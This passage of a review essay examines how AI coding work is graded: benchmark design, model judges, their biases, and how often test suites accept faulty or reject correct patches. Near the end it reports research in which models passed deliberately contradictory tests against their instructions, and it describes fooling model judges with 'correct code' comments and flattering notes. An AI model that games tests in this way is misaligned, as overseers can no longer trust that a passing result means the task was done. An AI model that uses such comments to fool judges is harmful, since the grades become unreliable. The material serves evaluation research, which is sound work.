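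The drawback is more room for disagreement about what the task requires. An agent can lose points for changing too little under thoroughness criteria and for changing too much under scope criteria. An agent that notices the second bug has to guess whether the maintainer would want it fixed in the same patch, because some maintainers prefer a separate patch for each problem. A test can show that both bugs are gone, but not whether the agent should have fixed the second one.

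Maintainers don't always hold their own projects to these standards either. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, up from 60% in the original version. Cognition's reviewers often found overlooked edge cases in the merged code, and in one project an automated audit found a security vulnerability. Correcting such faults improves the reference solution. But FrontierCode's central question is whether the maintainer would merge the patch, and maintainers did merge the code with these faults, so the benchmark is sometimes stricter than that question requires.

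### Doubts about the published claims

The claim that FrontierCode grades more accurately than its rivals rests largely on one number, which Lu and colleagues describe in two different ways. At the top of their announcement, they write that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false-positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro. Further down, they write that it makes 81% fewer misclassification errors than "other leading benchmarks", and they define misclassification to include false negatives.

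A benchmark can reduce false acceptances without reducing false rejections. Suppose it wrongly accepts 20 of every 100 faulty patches and wrongly rejects 20 of every 100 correct ones. Cutting false acceptances by 81% would leave about four, but the 20 false rejections could stay the same or increase. A stricter benchmark tends to accept fewer faulty patches because it accepts fewer patches overall, so the rate of false rejections is the more informative figure for FrontierCode. Lu and colleagues base the 81% figure on an analysis of agents' attempts, but they don't explain who decided which verdicts were wrong.

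Cognition also doesn't report how often FrontierCode's model grader agrees with the maintainers. DevBench reports the correlation between its judge's ratings and people's, and FrontierCode needs a similar figure at least as much, because one wrong verdict on a blocker can reduce a good score to zero. Cognition's page on version 2.0 refers readers to the original announcement for the grading methods. The maintainers could measure the agreement by grading a sample of agents' patches without seeing the model's verdicts. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the maintainers' authority extends only to the rubrics and not to how the model applies them.

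Outsiders can't make the comparison themselves because Cognition keeps the tasks private. It has a good reason, since public tasks could end up in the training data of new models, which might then reproduce solutions from memory. Cognition offers to evaluate any developer's model, but outsiders who doubt a result can't rerun the tests, and readers who think a blocker is unreasonable can't look it up. Epoch AI takes the scores for its own leaderboard from Cognition's data, so its figures aren't an independent check.

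Cognition also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells Devin, which runs on other companies' models, including the Claude models that lead the table. *Working at the frontier* (2026), an Anthropic article promoting Claude Fable 5, presents FrontierCode co-author Silas Alberti as someone who has tested nearly every Claude model inside Devin. None of this shows that the scores favor anyone. Cognition depends on choosing good models, so it has reason to measure them accurately, but it also has reason to publish a benchmark on which coding still looks unsolved. Public tasks or an outside audit would make these interests matter less.

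### Evidence for combining tests and reading

Lu and colleagues don't compare FrontierCode's mixture of methods with tests alone or a model alone, so their results don't show whether the mixture works better. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison for a narrower problem, choosing the best of several patches. A coding agent attempted each task in SWE-bench Verified 26 times. A second agent wrote tests for the reported bug, and a model read each patch and the log of the agent's work to estimate the probability that the attempt was correct.

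Both methods had weaknesses. For most tasks, fewer than 20% of the generated tests gave different results for the top-ranked correct and incorrect patches. Many tests didn't reproduce the bug, and many others failed even on the correct solution. For a small number of tasks, up to a tenth of the tests passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones.

The reading model could separate patches that passed the same tests, but it seemed to rely on the agent's account of its own work. In one log, the agent wrote that its fix worked and handled the edge cases. The patch was wrong, but the reading model accepted it. Jain and colleagues measured which parts of the log most influenced the model, and these statements ranked highest, though such measurements are only a rough guide to why a model reached its answer. The log also contained useful information, since the share of tasks solved fell from 42.8%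 to 37.6% when the reading model saw only the patch.

The combined method first discards every patch that isn't among the reading model's n favorites. It then removes patches that break more of the project's existing tests than the best of the others do. The score of each remaining patch is

score = number of generated tests passed + reading model's probability.

Because the probability lies between 0 and 1, it mainly breaks ties. Suppose n is 2 and three patches pass 7, 7 and 9 tests, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. The method discards the last patch despite its nine passes and chooses the first, which scores 7.8 against 7.6 for the second. Discarding the last patch is right if its two extra passes came from bad tests, but wrong if the patch is good and the reading model underestimated it.

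| How the patch is chosen | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no choice | 34.4% |
| Reading model alone | 42.8% |
| Tests alone | 43.7% |
| Reading model and the project's existing tests | 47.4% |
| Combined, with tests from a simpler method | 48.8% |
| Combined, without discarding any patches first | 49.8% |
| Full combined method | 51.0% |
| A perfect choice among the 26 attempts | 64.4% |

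The full method solved about 36 more of the 500 tasks than tests alone. Starting from 16 attempts by the coding agent, Jain and colleagues raised the share of tasks solved from 47.6% to 48.4% by adding five more attempts. Running the test-writing agent five more times instead raised it to 49.3%, usually at a lower cost.

These figures are from April 2025, and the reading model was weak by later standards. SWE-RM, which also reads the patch and the log, later raised one agent's score by about ten points without any generated tests. Tests may add less to a better reading model when the task is only to choose a patch. In training, however, Shum and colleagues got their best results by combining SWE-RM's scores with test results, which they describe as a noisy signal that carries little information.

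Both experiments support combining the two methods, but neither tests whether each method should have its own questions. Jain and colleagues used both tests and reading to decide whether a patch was correct, so each method could make up for the other's mistakes. In FrontierCode, tests and the model grader mostly answer different questions, so if the grader misjudges whether code is idiomatic, no test will correct the mistake. The closest evidence for dividing the questions comes from Zhong and colleagues, whose combination of tests and style checks matched people's ratings better than either did alone. But their style checks used fixed rules rather than a model.

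Rubrics also take a long time to write. A maintainer can spend 40 hours on a benchmark task but not on every incoming patch. Raghavendra and colleagues instead had an agent inspect the project and write the rubric, which helped them choose better patches.

Raghavendra and colleagues measured success with SWE-bench's tests, so they showed that the rubrics help to find patches that work, not that an agent can replace the maintainer. An agent can learn a project's conventions from its files, but much of what makes a criterion a blocker may not be written there. In the `LOG_WARNING()` task, an agent might well notice the mixed calls, but it would still have to guess whether the maintainer would reject the patch because of them.

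## How well models tell correct code from incorrect code by reading

FrontierCode checks correctness mainly with tests, but people who favor judging code by reading it would leave correctness to a model as well. That works only if the model notices when a plausible program, such as Program B, is wrong.

### Benchmarks that models outgrew

In some early benchmarks, a judge model had to read one contest solution and predict which result the contest site would return, such as "accepted", "wrong answer" or "time limit exceeded". This is harder than predicting only whether the solution is correct, because the judge also has to predict how an incorrect program fails.

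Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, used pairs instead. They reasoned that a model that solves a problem only on some attempts will also struggle to tell its good attempts from its bad ones. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times, dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one for each of the rest. Because one model wrote both answers, the judge couldn't find the right one by recognizing its author's style. Only 42 of the benchmark's 350 pairs are about code, and those come from LiveCodeBench, which collects programming contest problems.

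Each judge saw every pair in both orders and got no credit if its two verdicts contradicted each other. On the coding pairs, GPT-4o scored 59.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3%. Guessing would score about 25% under this rule, not the 50% that Tan and colleagues use for comparison, so both models did much better than guessing. The five reward models did not do much better than guessing, which would score 50% for them because they score each answer separately and the order can't change their verdicts. Four of them scored exactly 50% on code and the other scored 54.8%.

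Tan and colleagues tested four models as both solvers and judges, and all four were better at solving the coding problems than at judging the answers. GPT-4o solved 73.8% of the problems and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1%. The strict scoring rule explains part of the gap, since a judge had to be right twice and a solver only once. It can't explain all of it, because in mathematics the same models did better as judges than as solvers under the same rule.

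Reasoning models, which write out a long analysis before they answer, soon got nearly all the coding pairs right. DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.9%, and o3-mini at its highest effort scored 100%. GPT-4o's mistakes were no longer subtle enough to test these models, and with only 42 pairs, each one changes a score by 2.4 points. When Tan and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark with answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that model's score across all subjects fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. The difficulty of such a benchmark depends on which model wrote its wrong answers, so it needs new wrong answers as models improve.

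### CodeJudgeBench

Jiang and colleagues built CodeJudgeBench on a larger scale and with stronger writers. They started from 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems published between May 2023 and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of the answers, and four other models contributed to the first task below. The benchmark has 5,352 pairs in three tasks:

- **Code generation (2,103 pairs).** The judge reads a problem and two programs, and picks the correct program.
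- **Code repair (2,409 pairs).** The judge also sees a faulty program and its error message, and picks the repair that works.
- **Test generation (840 pairs).** The judge reads a problem and two test cases with different inputs, and picks the one with the right expected output.

A program counts as correct if it passed all of LiveCodeBench's tests for the problem, and a test case counts as correct if its output matches the known one. General-purpose models are prompted to solve the problem themselves before comparing the answers, and they can't declare a tie. The results are averaged over both orders of the answers, so they aren't comparable with JudgeBench's.

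They tested 26 judges. The table gives the accuracy of 13 of them in percent.

| Judge | Reasoning model | Generation | Hard generation pairs | Repair | Tests | Average of the three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 82.0 | 62.2 | 84.9 | 79.5 | 82.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | yes | 79.2 | 56.3 | 83.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 |
| QwQ-32B | yes | 76.9 | 49.3 | 78.2 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
| Claude 4 Opus | yes | 75.9 | 51.8 | 81.4 | 71.8 | 76.4 |
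| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | 77.2 | 55.1 | 77.0 | 69.8 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | yes | 74.9 | 47.4 | 75.1 | 67.3 | 72.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | yes | 66.3 | 43.2 | 70.9 | 65.7 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 71.2 | 47.8 | 71.5 | 54.1 | 65.6 |
| RM-R1-32B | yes | 65.8 | 37.9 | 63.9 | 58.2 | 62.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 58.3 | 43.9 | 65.9 | 53.2 | 59.1 |
| Self-Taught-70B | no | 57.4 | 42.9 | 59.9 | 51.7 | 56.4 |
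| Gemini 2.0 Flash | no | 53.2 | 43.4 | 57.9 | 53.3 | 54.8 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | no | 54.0 | 50.7 | 45.6 | 59.2 | 52.9 |

Reasoning made more difference than size or training as a judge. The 17 reasoning models averaged between 62.6% and 82.1%, while the nine others averaged between 52.9% and 59.1%. Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose reasoning model, beat the 70-billion-parameter Self-Taught, which Meta had trained as a judge. RM-R1-32B, a reasoning model trained as a judge, did worse than general-purpose models of its size. Jiang and colleagues suspect that its training data contained too little code and too many examples of general human preferences.

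The low scores on hard pairs and the high scores on easy ones partly result from how the pairs were classed. Jiang and colleagues rated each pair easy, medium or hard by how many of the best judges got it right, so a hard pair is one that strong judges got wrong. Scores reached 99% on the easy generation pairs, while 21 of the 26 judges scored below 50% on the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. AceCodeRM-7B, which had the lowest average, scored 50.7% on the hard generation pairs and beat QwQ-32B, probably because its mistakes have little in common with those of the judges used to rate difficulty.

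Wrong labels would also tend to be more common among the hard pairs. If a correct program failed the tests, good judges would disagree with its label, and the pair would look difficult. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 62.2% is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy on difficult problems chosen in some other way. The overall figures are more reliable, although they too leave out every problem on which the model that wrote the programs always succeeded or always failed.

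### Order, ties and authorship

Answer order changed scores by up to 14 points, and the better order depended on the model and task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RM-R1-32B did better in all three tasks when the correct answer came second. Qwen3-32B did better in code generation when the correct program came first, and in code repair when it came second. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected.

Position bias hurts a judge more when it has to get several comparisons right in a row. Jiang and colleagues collected five solutions to each problem, had the judge compare each correct one with every incorrect one, and counted a success only if the correct solution won every time. AceReason-Nemotron-14B averaged 73.9% on single pairs and Qwen3-14B averaged 71.2%, but on this stricter test, using solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, AceReason scored 61.1% and Qwen3 scored 65.2%. Jiang and colleagues attributed this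 to AceReason's position bias.

Counting ties as errors makes pointwise judging look worse than it is. QwQ-32B scored the correct program higher in 46% of comparisons, the incorrect one higher in 7%, and both the same in 47%. When the scores differed, it was right 86% of the time. Breaking ties at random would raise its accuracy to about 69%, compared with roughly 76% when it chose directly between the two programs. This narrows pairwise judging's lead from thirty points to about seven. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is an exception, since it favored the incorrect program more often than the correct one.

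Comments made little difference in this benchmark. Removing them lowered the average accuracy of 12 judges from 70.3% to 69.3%, although QwQ-32B and Claude 4 Sonnet did slightly better without them. Jiang and colleagues call the decline significant, but it is small compared with the effect of order. Showing judges the writer's whole response, including the text around the code, raised the average to 71.4%, though Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more than a percentage point. This text can help a judge follow the code, but the model under review wrote it, and Jain and colleagues found that a reading model gave too much weight to an agent's claims of success.

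Which model wrote the code mattered more. When those 12 judges saw only the code, they averaged 79.5% on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 69.3% on programs by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 62.1% on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jiang and colleagues suggest that coding style or formatting influences the verdicts. Much of the gap probably comes from problem difficulty, because each pair needs an incorrect program and stronger models fail on harder problems. But difficulty doesn't easily explain why the judges' relative strengths also changed with the model that wrote the code. For instance, QwQ-32B was particularly good on Claude's code, and RM-R1-32B on Gemini's.

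In the version of the paper published at the ACL conference in July 2026, Jiang and colleagues also tested altered variable names and misleading comments, and they report that all the models were sensitive to both. The scores above are for models released up to mid-2025, and later models have improved. By reading alone, GPT-5.5 correctly judged more than 90% of the contest programs used to test Arbiter. But those were different programs, judged one at a time, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

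Other researchers use CodeJudgeBench to pick their judges. *DevBench* chose Gemini 2.5 Flash partly for its 74.7% average on that benchmark and partly because no other model in the comparison came from the same company. That average measures how well the model chooses between two answers to contest problems, whereas the judge in DevBench has to rate how relevant and helpful a completion is. DevBench's own comparison of the judge's ratings with human ratings is better evidence that the judge suits this task.

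### Changing only the surface of a program

A reader who understands a program should judge it the same way after someone renames its variables. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover*, using programs people had submitted to beginners' contests on the site AtCoder. For each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), they took one correct and one incorrect solution to each of 200 problems, 2,000 programs in all. The incorrect solutions all compiled but gave a wrong answer, and the researchers removed all existing comments from the programs.

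They then made six changes, none of which affects what the program does:

- a comment reading "correct code"
- a comment saying that an expert wrote the program
- a comment saying that a beginner wrote it
- two or three comments that misdescribe what the code does
- random 24-letter names for the variables
- an added function that the program never calls

The judges saw one program at a time and had to reason step by step before deciding whether it was correct. The table shows two judges' error rates on the Python programs, in percent, converted from the published accuracies.

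| Change | GPT-4o: false rejections | GPT-4o: false acceptances | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: false rejections | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: false acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 36.9 | 35.8 | 19.3 |
| "Correct code" | 7.8 | 49.0 | 17.2 | 34.7 |
| Expert author | 15.4 | 39.2 | 36.8 | 18.7 |
| Beginner author | 20.4 | 29.0 | 46.8 | 13.2 |
| Misleading comments | 39.5 | 17.5 | 51.3 | 14.5 |
| Random long names | 12.7 | 44.6 | 27.0 | 31.0 |
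| Unused function | 22.3 | 32.8 | 39.3 | 19.8 |

Even without any changes, these judges could not have replaced tests. If half of the programs are faulty, about three in ten of the programs GPT-4o accepts are faulty.

Most of the changes made a judge more lenient or more severe without making it much worse at telling good programs from bad. With the "correct code" comment, GPT-4o accepted more programs of both kinds, and its accuracy over all the Python programs fell only from 73.9% to 71.6%. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 70.7%, because it had been rejecting half of the correct programs and the comment made it more lenient. These averages hide a serious weakness, because GPT-4o would accept nearly half of the faulty programs if only those carried the comment.

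Of the changes, the misleading comments had the largest effect on GPT-4o. They are also the least superficial, since a human reviewer might reasonably object to a comment that describes a different task. However, the judges had to decide whether the program worked, and comments don't affect that. In both model families, the larger model was affected more. Averaged over the languages, the misleading comments changed accuracy on correct and faulty programs by 20.8 points for GPT-4o and 16.1 for GPT-4o-mini, and by 19.1 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 11.7 for the 8B version.

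Moon and colleagues examined the effects of names and unused code more closely, using Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge and again testing on Python. Random names of two letters or more made the judge more lenient, and longer names had a larger effect. People tend to find such names harder to read, so the judge was probably not reacting to readability as a person would. Adding one unused function raised the rate at which it accepted faulty programs from 36.5% to 43.2%, and adding eight raised it to 53.4%. Across the judges tested, a single unused function raised this rate for some and lowered it for others.

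They also asked Gemini to write test cases before reaching its verdict. Misleading comments then changed its accuracy by about 3 points instead of 11 to 13. But it remained about as vulnerable to the "correct code" comment, and its accuracy on unaltered programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%. Writing tests therefore protected it much less than running them would.

All of these judges are from GPT-4o's generation, and none is a reasoning model like those that did well on CodeJudgeBench. The later version of that paper reports sensitivity that shows reasoning doesn't remove the problem, but the figures in the table may be too high for current models.

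### Notes about the answers

A judge's prompt can also contain information about the answers, such as which model wrote each one. Zhao and colleagues left the CodeJudgeBench pairs unchanged and added one of 11 notes to the prompt, all of which single out the first answer. One note describes the first answer as a revision edited for clarity and correctness, and the second as an unrefined draft. Others say that developers prefer the first answer, that it follows an expert handbook or that a well-known model produced it. Zhao and colleagues placed the correct program first and then second to test the note's effect both when it favors the right answer and when it favors the wrong one.

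Let a be the accuracy in percent when the correct answer comes first, and b the accuracy when it comes second. Overall accuracy is again the average of the two, and the share of verdicts in which the judge picks the first answer is

(a + 100 − b) / 2.

A judge with no bias towards either position has a share of 50%. The table gives both measures, calculated from the published results for code generation with two small open models.

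| Judge | Note about the first answer | a | b | Overall accuracy | First answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | None | 61.0 | 44.3 | 52.6 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Confident, constructive tone | 92.6 | 8.4 | 50.5 | 92.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Refined revision | 86.9 | 16.8 | 51.9 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Long and highly detailed | 30.4 | 72.1 | 51.2 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 67.5 | 75.4 | 71.5 | 46.0 |
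| Qwen3-4B | Confident, constructive tone | 76.4 | 66.9 | 71.6 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Refined revision | 76.7 | 65.5 | 71.1 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Long and highly detailed | 57.6 | 80.2 | 68.9 | 38.7 |

Qwen2.5-Coder-3B could barely tell the programs apart and mostly followed the note. Qwen3-4B distinguished them better and was less affected by the note, but a note could still change its accuracy by about ten points when the programs were shown in one order. Overall accuracy hardly changed for either model, which hid the effect. The effect would matter in practice if only one answer came with a flattering description. Leaving out such descriptions is a simple precaution, and *DevBench* hides the name of the model that wrote each completion from its judge.

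The notes also made Qwen2.5-Coder-3B look more reliable. Given the same prompt twice, it repeated its verdict on 58.6% of code generation pairs without a note and on 86.1% with the note about a confident tone. It became more consistent because it was following the note, and its accuracy didn't improve. Repeating a prompt therefore measures noise but can't detect a steady bias.

Qwen3-4B's accuracy covers only 44% of the items, which limits what these experiments show. The model gave no usable verdict on the rest, often because it kept writing until it ran out of space, and Zhao and colleagues left those items out.

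The other problem is with the results for a GPT model, which was tested only with the correct answer first. Its accuracy on code generation reportedly rose from 80.0% to 89.2% with the note about a refined revision and fell to 70.0% with the note about length. For Qwen3-4B in the same order, the published changes are also +9.22 and −9.94 points. The two models' changes match to two decimal places for all 11 notes in all three tasks. Separate measurements of two models would almost never agree like this, so the GPT figures shouldn't count as evidence that such notes affect stronger judges equally until someone explains the match.

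### Predicting a verdict or writing tests

*Benchmarking Code Verification Strategies with LLMs-as-a-judge* (ICLR 2026) compares running generated tests with asking a model directly whether the code is correct. Both methods did poorly on harder problems. Combining generated tests with "implicit verification", apparently the model's own prediction, consistently did better than either alone. In R2E-Gym, combining generated tests with a model that judges by reading also helped to choose better patches.

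The paper also reports that models wrote more accurate and more varied tests when they wrote them one after another, with the earlier ones in view, than when they wrote each test independently. Results from weak generated tests therefore call for caution, because a better way of generating the tests could change which method performs best.

Reading may be good enough for choosing training data, where single mistakes matter less. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) compares training a model on solutions selected by tests with training it on solutions selected by a judge model. The judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7, considered code quality and common programming practice as well as correctness. Their selections worked about as well as solutions that had passed a structured test suite, and better than solutions that had passed only minimal tests. The judges could also keep good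 solutions that a brittle test would have rejected. But the experiment measured the trained model, not the accuracy of the judges' verdicts, so their selections may have been useful for reasons other than correctness. Someone deciding whether to install one program also can't rely on errors averaging out over thousands of examples.

### An experiment that would settle the dispute

The figures so far show that reading code used to be a poor substitute for running it and has become a much better one. They don't show how much current models still benefit from running code, because TIR-Judge's gains came partly from its training, and Deng and colleagues gave tools to a small model but not to GPT-5.5.

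A fair experiment would give the same current models the same pairs and the same budget, with and without the ability to run code. Otherwise, a gain from running code could simply come from spending more. Models that only read the code could spend their budget on longer reasoning or on several independent verdicts and a vote. For models that can run code, the budget would have to cover the sandbox and the text they read back from it. A third group could write tests, run them and accept the result without further judgment, which would show whether the model's own reading adds anything.

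The choice of pairs matters as much as the budget. Current models should write the programs, since older models' mistakes may be too easy to spot, and someone should check the labels on every pair where strong judges disagree with the tests. Difficulty should be measured by something other than the judges' failures, such as the share of human contestants who solved the problem. Each judge should see each pair in both orders and also judge single programs, because a pairwise score can't show whether a judge accepts almost everything. Repeating the experiment with misleading comments in the code would show whether running the code stops a judge from trusting them.

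If the readers did as well as the tool users on the same budget, there would be little reason to build an environment just for judging programs like these. If the tool users did better, their lead on each kind of fault would show where the environment is worth its cost. For example, reading might be enough to detect a simple logic error, but not to detect that a program is slightly too slow. The experiment would still cover only code that someone can run.

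## How often tests accept bad code and reject good code

That experiment would depend on its labels, and most such labels come from test suites. A failed test shows only that the program's behavior differed from the test's expected result. A suite can reject a program that does what the task asks or accept one that doesn't.

A test suite may lack the case that would expose a fault, as the two-case suite does with Program B. It may also check for something the task never mentions, so that correct code fails. The code's author may try to pass the tests instead of doing the task, which matters when the two conflict. Code may also have a fault that nobody would write a test for, such as an awkward design that the maintainer would reject. Adding tests helps with missing cases, but it doesn't catch awkward designs and can make the suite stricter than the task.

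Published error rates also use different denominators. A false-acceptance rate is the share of faulty programs that pass the tests, but most audits start with programs that passed and report what share of them are faulty. Suppose a model writes 80 correct programs, which all pass, and 20 faulty ones, of which 10 pass. The false-acceptance rate is 50%, but only 10 of the 90 passing programs, or 11%, are faulty.

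### Missing cases

In LiveCodeBench, which supplies the labels for CodeJudgeBench, a language model produces the test inputs and a known correct solution computes the expected outputs. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* took model-written solutions that had passed these tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming site with its own private tests. LeetCode found errors in 20% of the solutions for medium problems and 40% for hard ones.

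The researchers also ran LiveCodeBench's tests on incorrect programs for problems from another site, AtCoder. Forty tests per problem caught 79% of these programs, but they caught every known incorrect program for only 20% of the problems. The second measure is much stricter because a problem can have dozens of incorrect programs.

Adding more tests of the same kind helps less and less. If each test had a probability p of exposing a fault, independently of the others, n tests would expose it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. But tests from one generator tend to miss the same faults. The paper therefore replaces n in this formula with an effective number of tests,

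m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between tests. Suppose p is 10% and ρ is 0.05. Ten tests then catch the fault 52% of the time, 100 tests 83% and 1,000 tests 87%. Since m can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here, no number of tests gets past 88%. With Program B, a generator that draws large random numbers for both the list and the target will almost never produce a target that is exactly twice a number in the list. A thousand more cases from the same generator would have the same gap.

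Improving the test inputs exposed more incorrect programs than adding more inputs. On a larger set of contest problems, 100 random tests caught 83% of the incorrect programs, while 50 tests from a model that had first studied people's correct and incorrect submissions caught 94%.

Test suites for real projects have gaps too. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* examines 877 patches from three coding agents that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developer's pull request changed. When the researchers ran all of the project's tests, 68 patches (7.8%) failed. One of these patches changed how Django encodes session data in an older format. It passed the tests SWE-bench runs but failed another that checks the matching decoding function.

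To find faults that the developers' tests also miss, the researchers had a model write tests on which the agent's patch and the developer's fix give different results. The model succeeded for 260 patches (29.6%). A difference isn't necessarily a fault, so the researchers examined 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and four right, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

One of the wrong patches was for the mathematics library SymPy, which in one mode rejected points for having imaginary coordinates when they had none. The patch turned off the check in that mode, so SymPy then accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. One undecided case involved saving and reloading a chart in the plotting library Matplotlib. After reloading, the object that draws the chart is still accessible in the developer's version but not in the agent's, and the issue doesn't specify whether it should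 be.

If the 77 patches are typical, about 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' scores by about six percentage points. The 11% figure counts every undecided patch as correct. Counting them all as wrong would raise it to about 31%, so vague task descriptions make the figure more uncertain than the small sample does.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found a higher figure with tougher tests. They had a model write tests for the code around each fix, then write plausible but wrong patches, and then write more tests to catch the wrong patches that still passed. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches (19.8%) from the 30 leading agents. The average score fell by 14.6 points, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it to fifth place. On 150 tasks from the harder SWE-Bench Pro, the average fell by 16.5 points,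 so a benchmark can be difficult for models and still have weak tests.

Yu and colleagues call all the rejected patches incorrect, which assumes that every new test is fair. Their main example is a Django task about passing a database password to another program. The developer's fix converts the password to text. 25 agent patches that don't convert it passed the original tests but fail the new one, which uses a password that isn't text. But the task, as the paper summarizes it, doesn't mention such passwords, so one could argue that the new test goes beyond what the task required. Yu and colleagues also classified 100 rejected patches by type of error and found mostly faulty logic (47) and incomplete fixes (35). Every patch received an error type, so the classification doesn't show how many were acceptable alternatives.

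### Tests stricter than the task

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that adding tests to a suite that code must pass in full can only shrink the set of accepted patches. Whether the newly rejected patches are faulty depends on the expected results in the new tests. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests they had added and found some tied to details of the developer's fix in 53 of the 500 tasks. They revised or removed those tests and reported a false-negative rate of 10.6%. That rate is the share of tasks affected and doesn't measure how many correct patches the tests would have rejected.

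The original tests have the same problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, describes an audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One task asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, and the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a valid solution without it crashes before the tests begin.
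- In 18.8%, the tests checked behavior that the description left out. One pull request had fixed three problems in a SymPy function, and the task described only one of them.
- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

OpenAI chose these tasks because a model often failed them, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, which means at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed" but gives an earlier estimate of only 5% to 10% for the benchmark's error rate. Epoch AI also leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its machines, for example because their tests need network access.

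Claude Opus 5 reached 97% on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard by September 2026, even though OpenAI considered 82 of the 500 tasks flawed. The model failed only 15 tasks, so if the tests hadn't changed, it passed at least 67 of those 82. A strong model may pass an unfair test by guessing some unstated requirements from the project's conventions or by remembering the developer's fix from training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and that all three models it probed could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes. Passing a test that requires an unstated detail may therefore mean that the model had seen the answer.

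OpenAI initially recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that automated screening flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their verdicts marked 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. A separate review by coding agents, with a researcher making the final decision, marked 200 as broken, or 27.4%. Missing test cases were the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

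These audits count flawed tasks, but someone using a test suite needs to know how often its verdicts are wrong. The company Datacurve estimated this for SWE-Bench Pro in May 2026, according to VentureBeat. It ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 randomly chosen tasks, then used a judge model to decide whether each patch solved the problem. Measured against the judge's verdicts, the tests accepted 8.5% of the wrong patches and rejected 24% of the correct ones. The figures for Datacurve's own benchmark, DeepSWE, were 0.3% and 1.1%.

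DeepSWE may well have fairer tests. They are handwritten for new tasks, and Epoch AI notes that they check the program's visible behavior rather than how it is built. But Datacurve was comparing its own product with a rival, much as Cognition did with FrontierCode. The comparison also treats a model's verdicts as correct, so when the model misjudges a patch, the mistake counts as an error by the tests.

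### Code written for the tests

A program can pass because its author followed the tests instead of the task where the two conflict. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often models do this by making tests contradict the task. In one version they changed an expected result to a wrong one, and in another they added a check that conflicts with an existing one. They told the models to follow the task and to stop if the tests were wrong, so any pass meant that a model had disobeyed its instructions.

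On 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when a test's expected result had been changed and 54% when tests conflicted with each other. With conflicting tests, o3 passed 49% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. The problem was much rarer on short contest programs, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the tasks with a changed result.

These rates show how little a pass proves when the tests are wrong and the model can see them. They don't mean that half of all ordinary passes are dishonest, because a model can pass a normal task by solving the problem, whereas every honest attempt fails in this experiment. The models tested were released in 2025 or earlier.

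Hiding the tests from the models reduced the rate to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. On contest programs with conflicting checks, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the SWE-bench version, letting a model stop and ask for human help reduced the rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

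Two Claude models that read the record of another model's work detected 86% to 89% of the improper passes on contest programs, but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks.

A model can also fit its code too closely to the tests without breaking any instructions. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents revised patches until they passed tests that a model had written. At first, 229 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed these visible tests, and 50 of them (21.8%) failed the benchmark's hidden ones. After revision, 251 passed the visible tests and 64 of them (25.5%) failed the hidden ones. The number of patches that passed the visible tests therefore rose by 22, but the number that also passed the hidden tests rose by only eight. For GPT-4o, the increases were 22 and nine. The feedback was useful, but more than half of the apparent improvement came from patches that failed the hidden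 tests.

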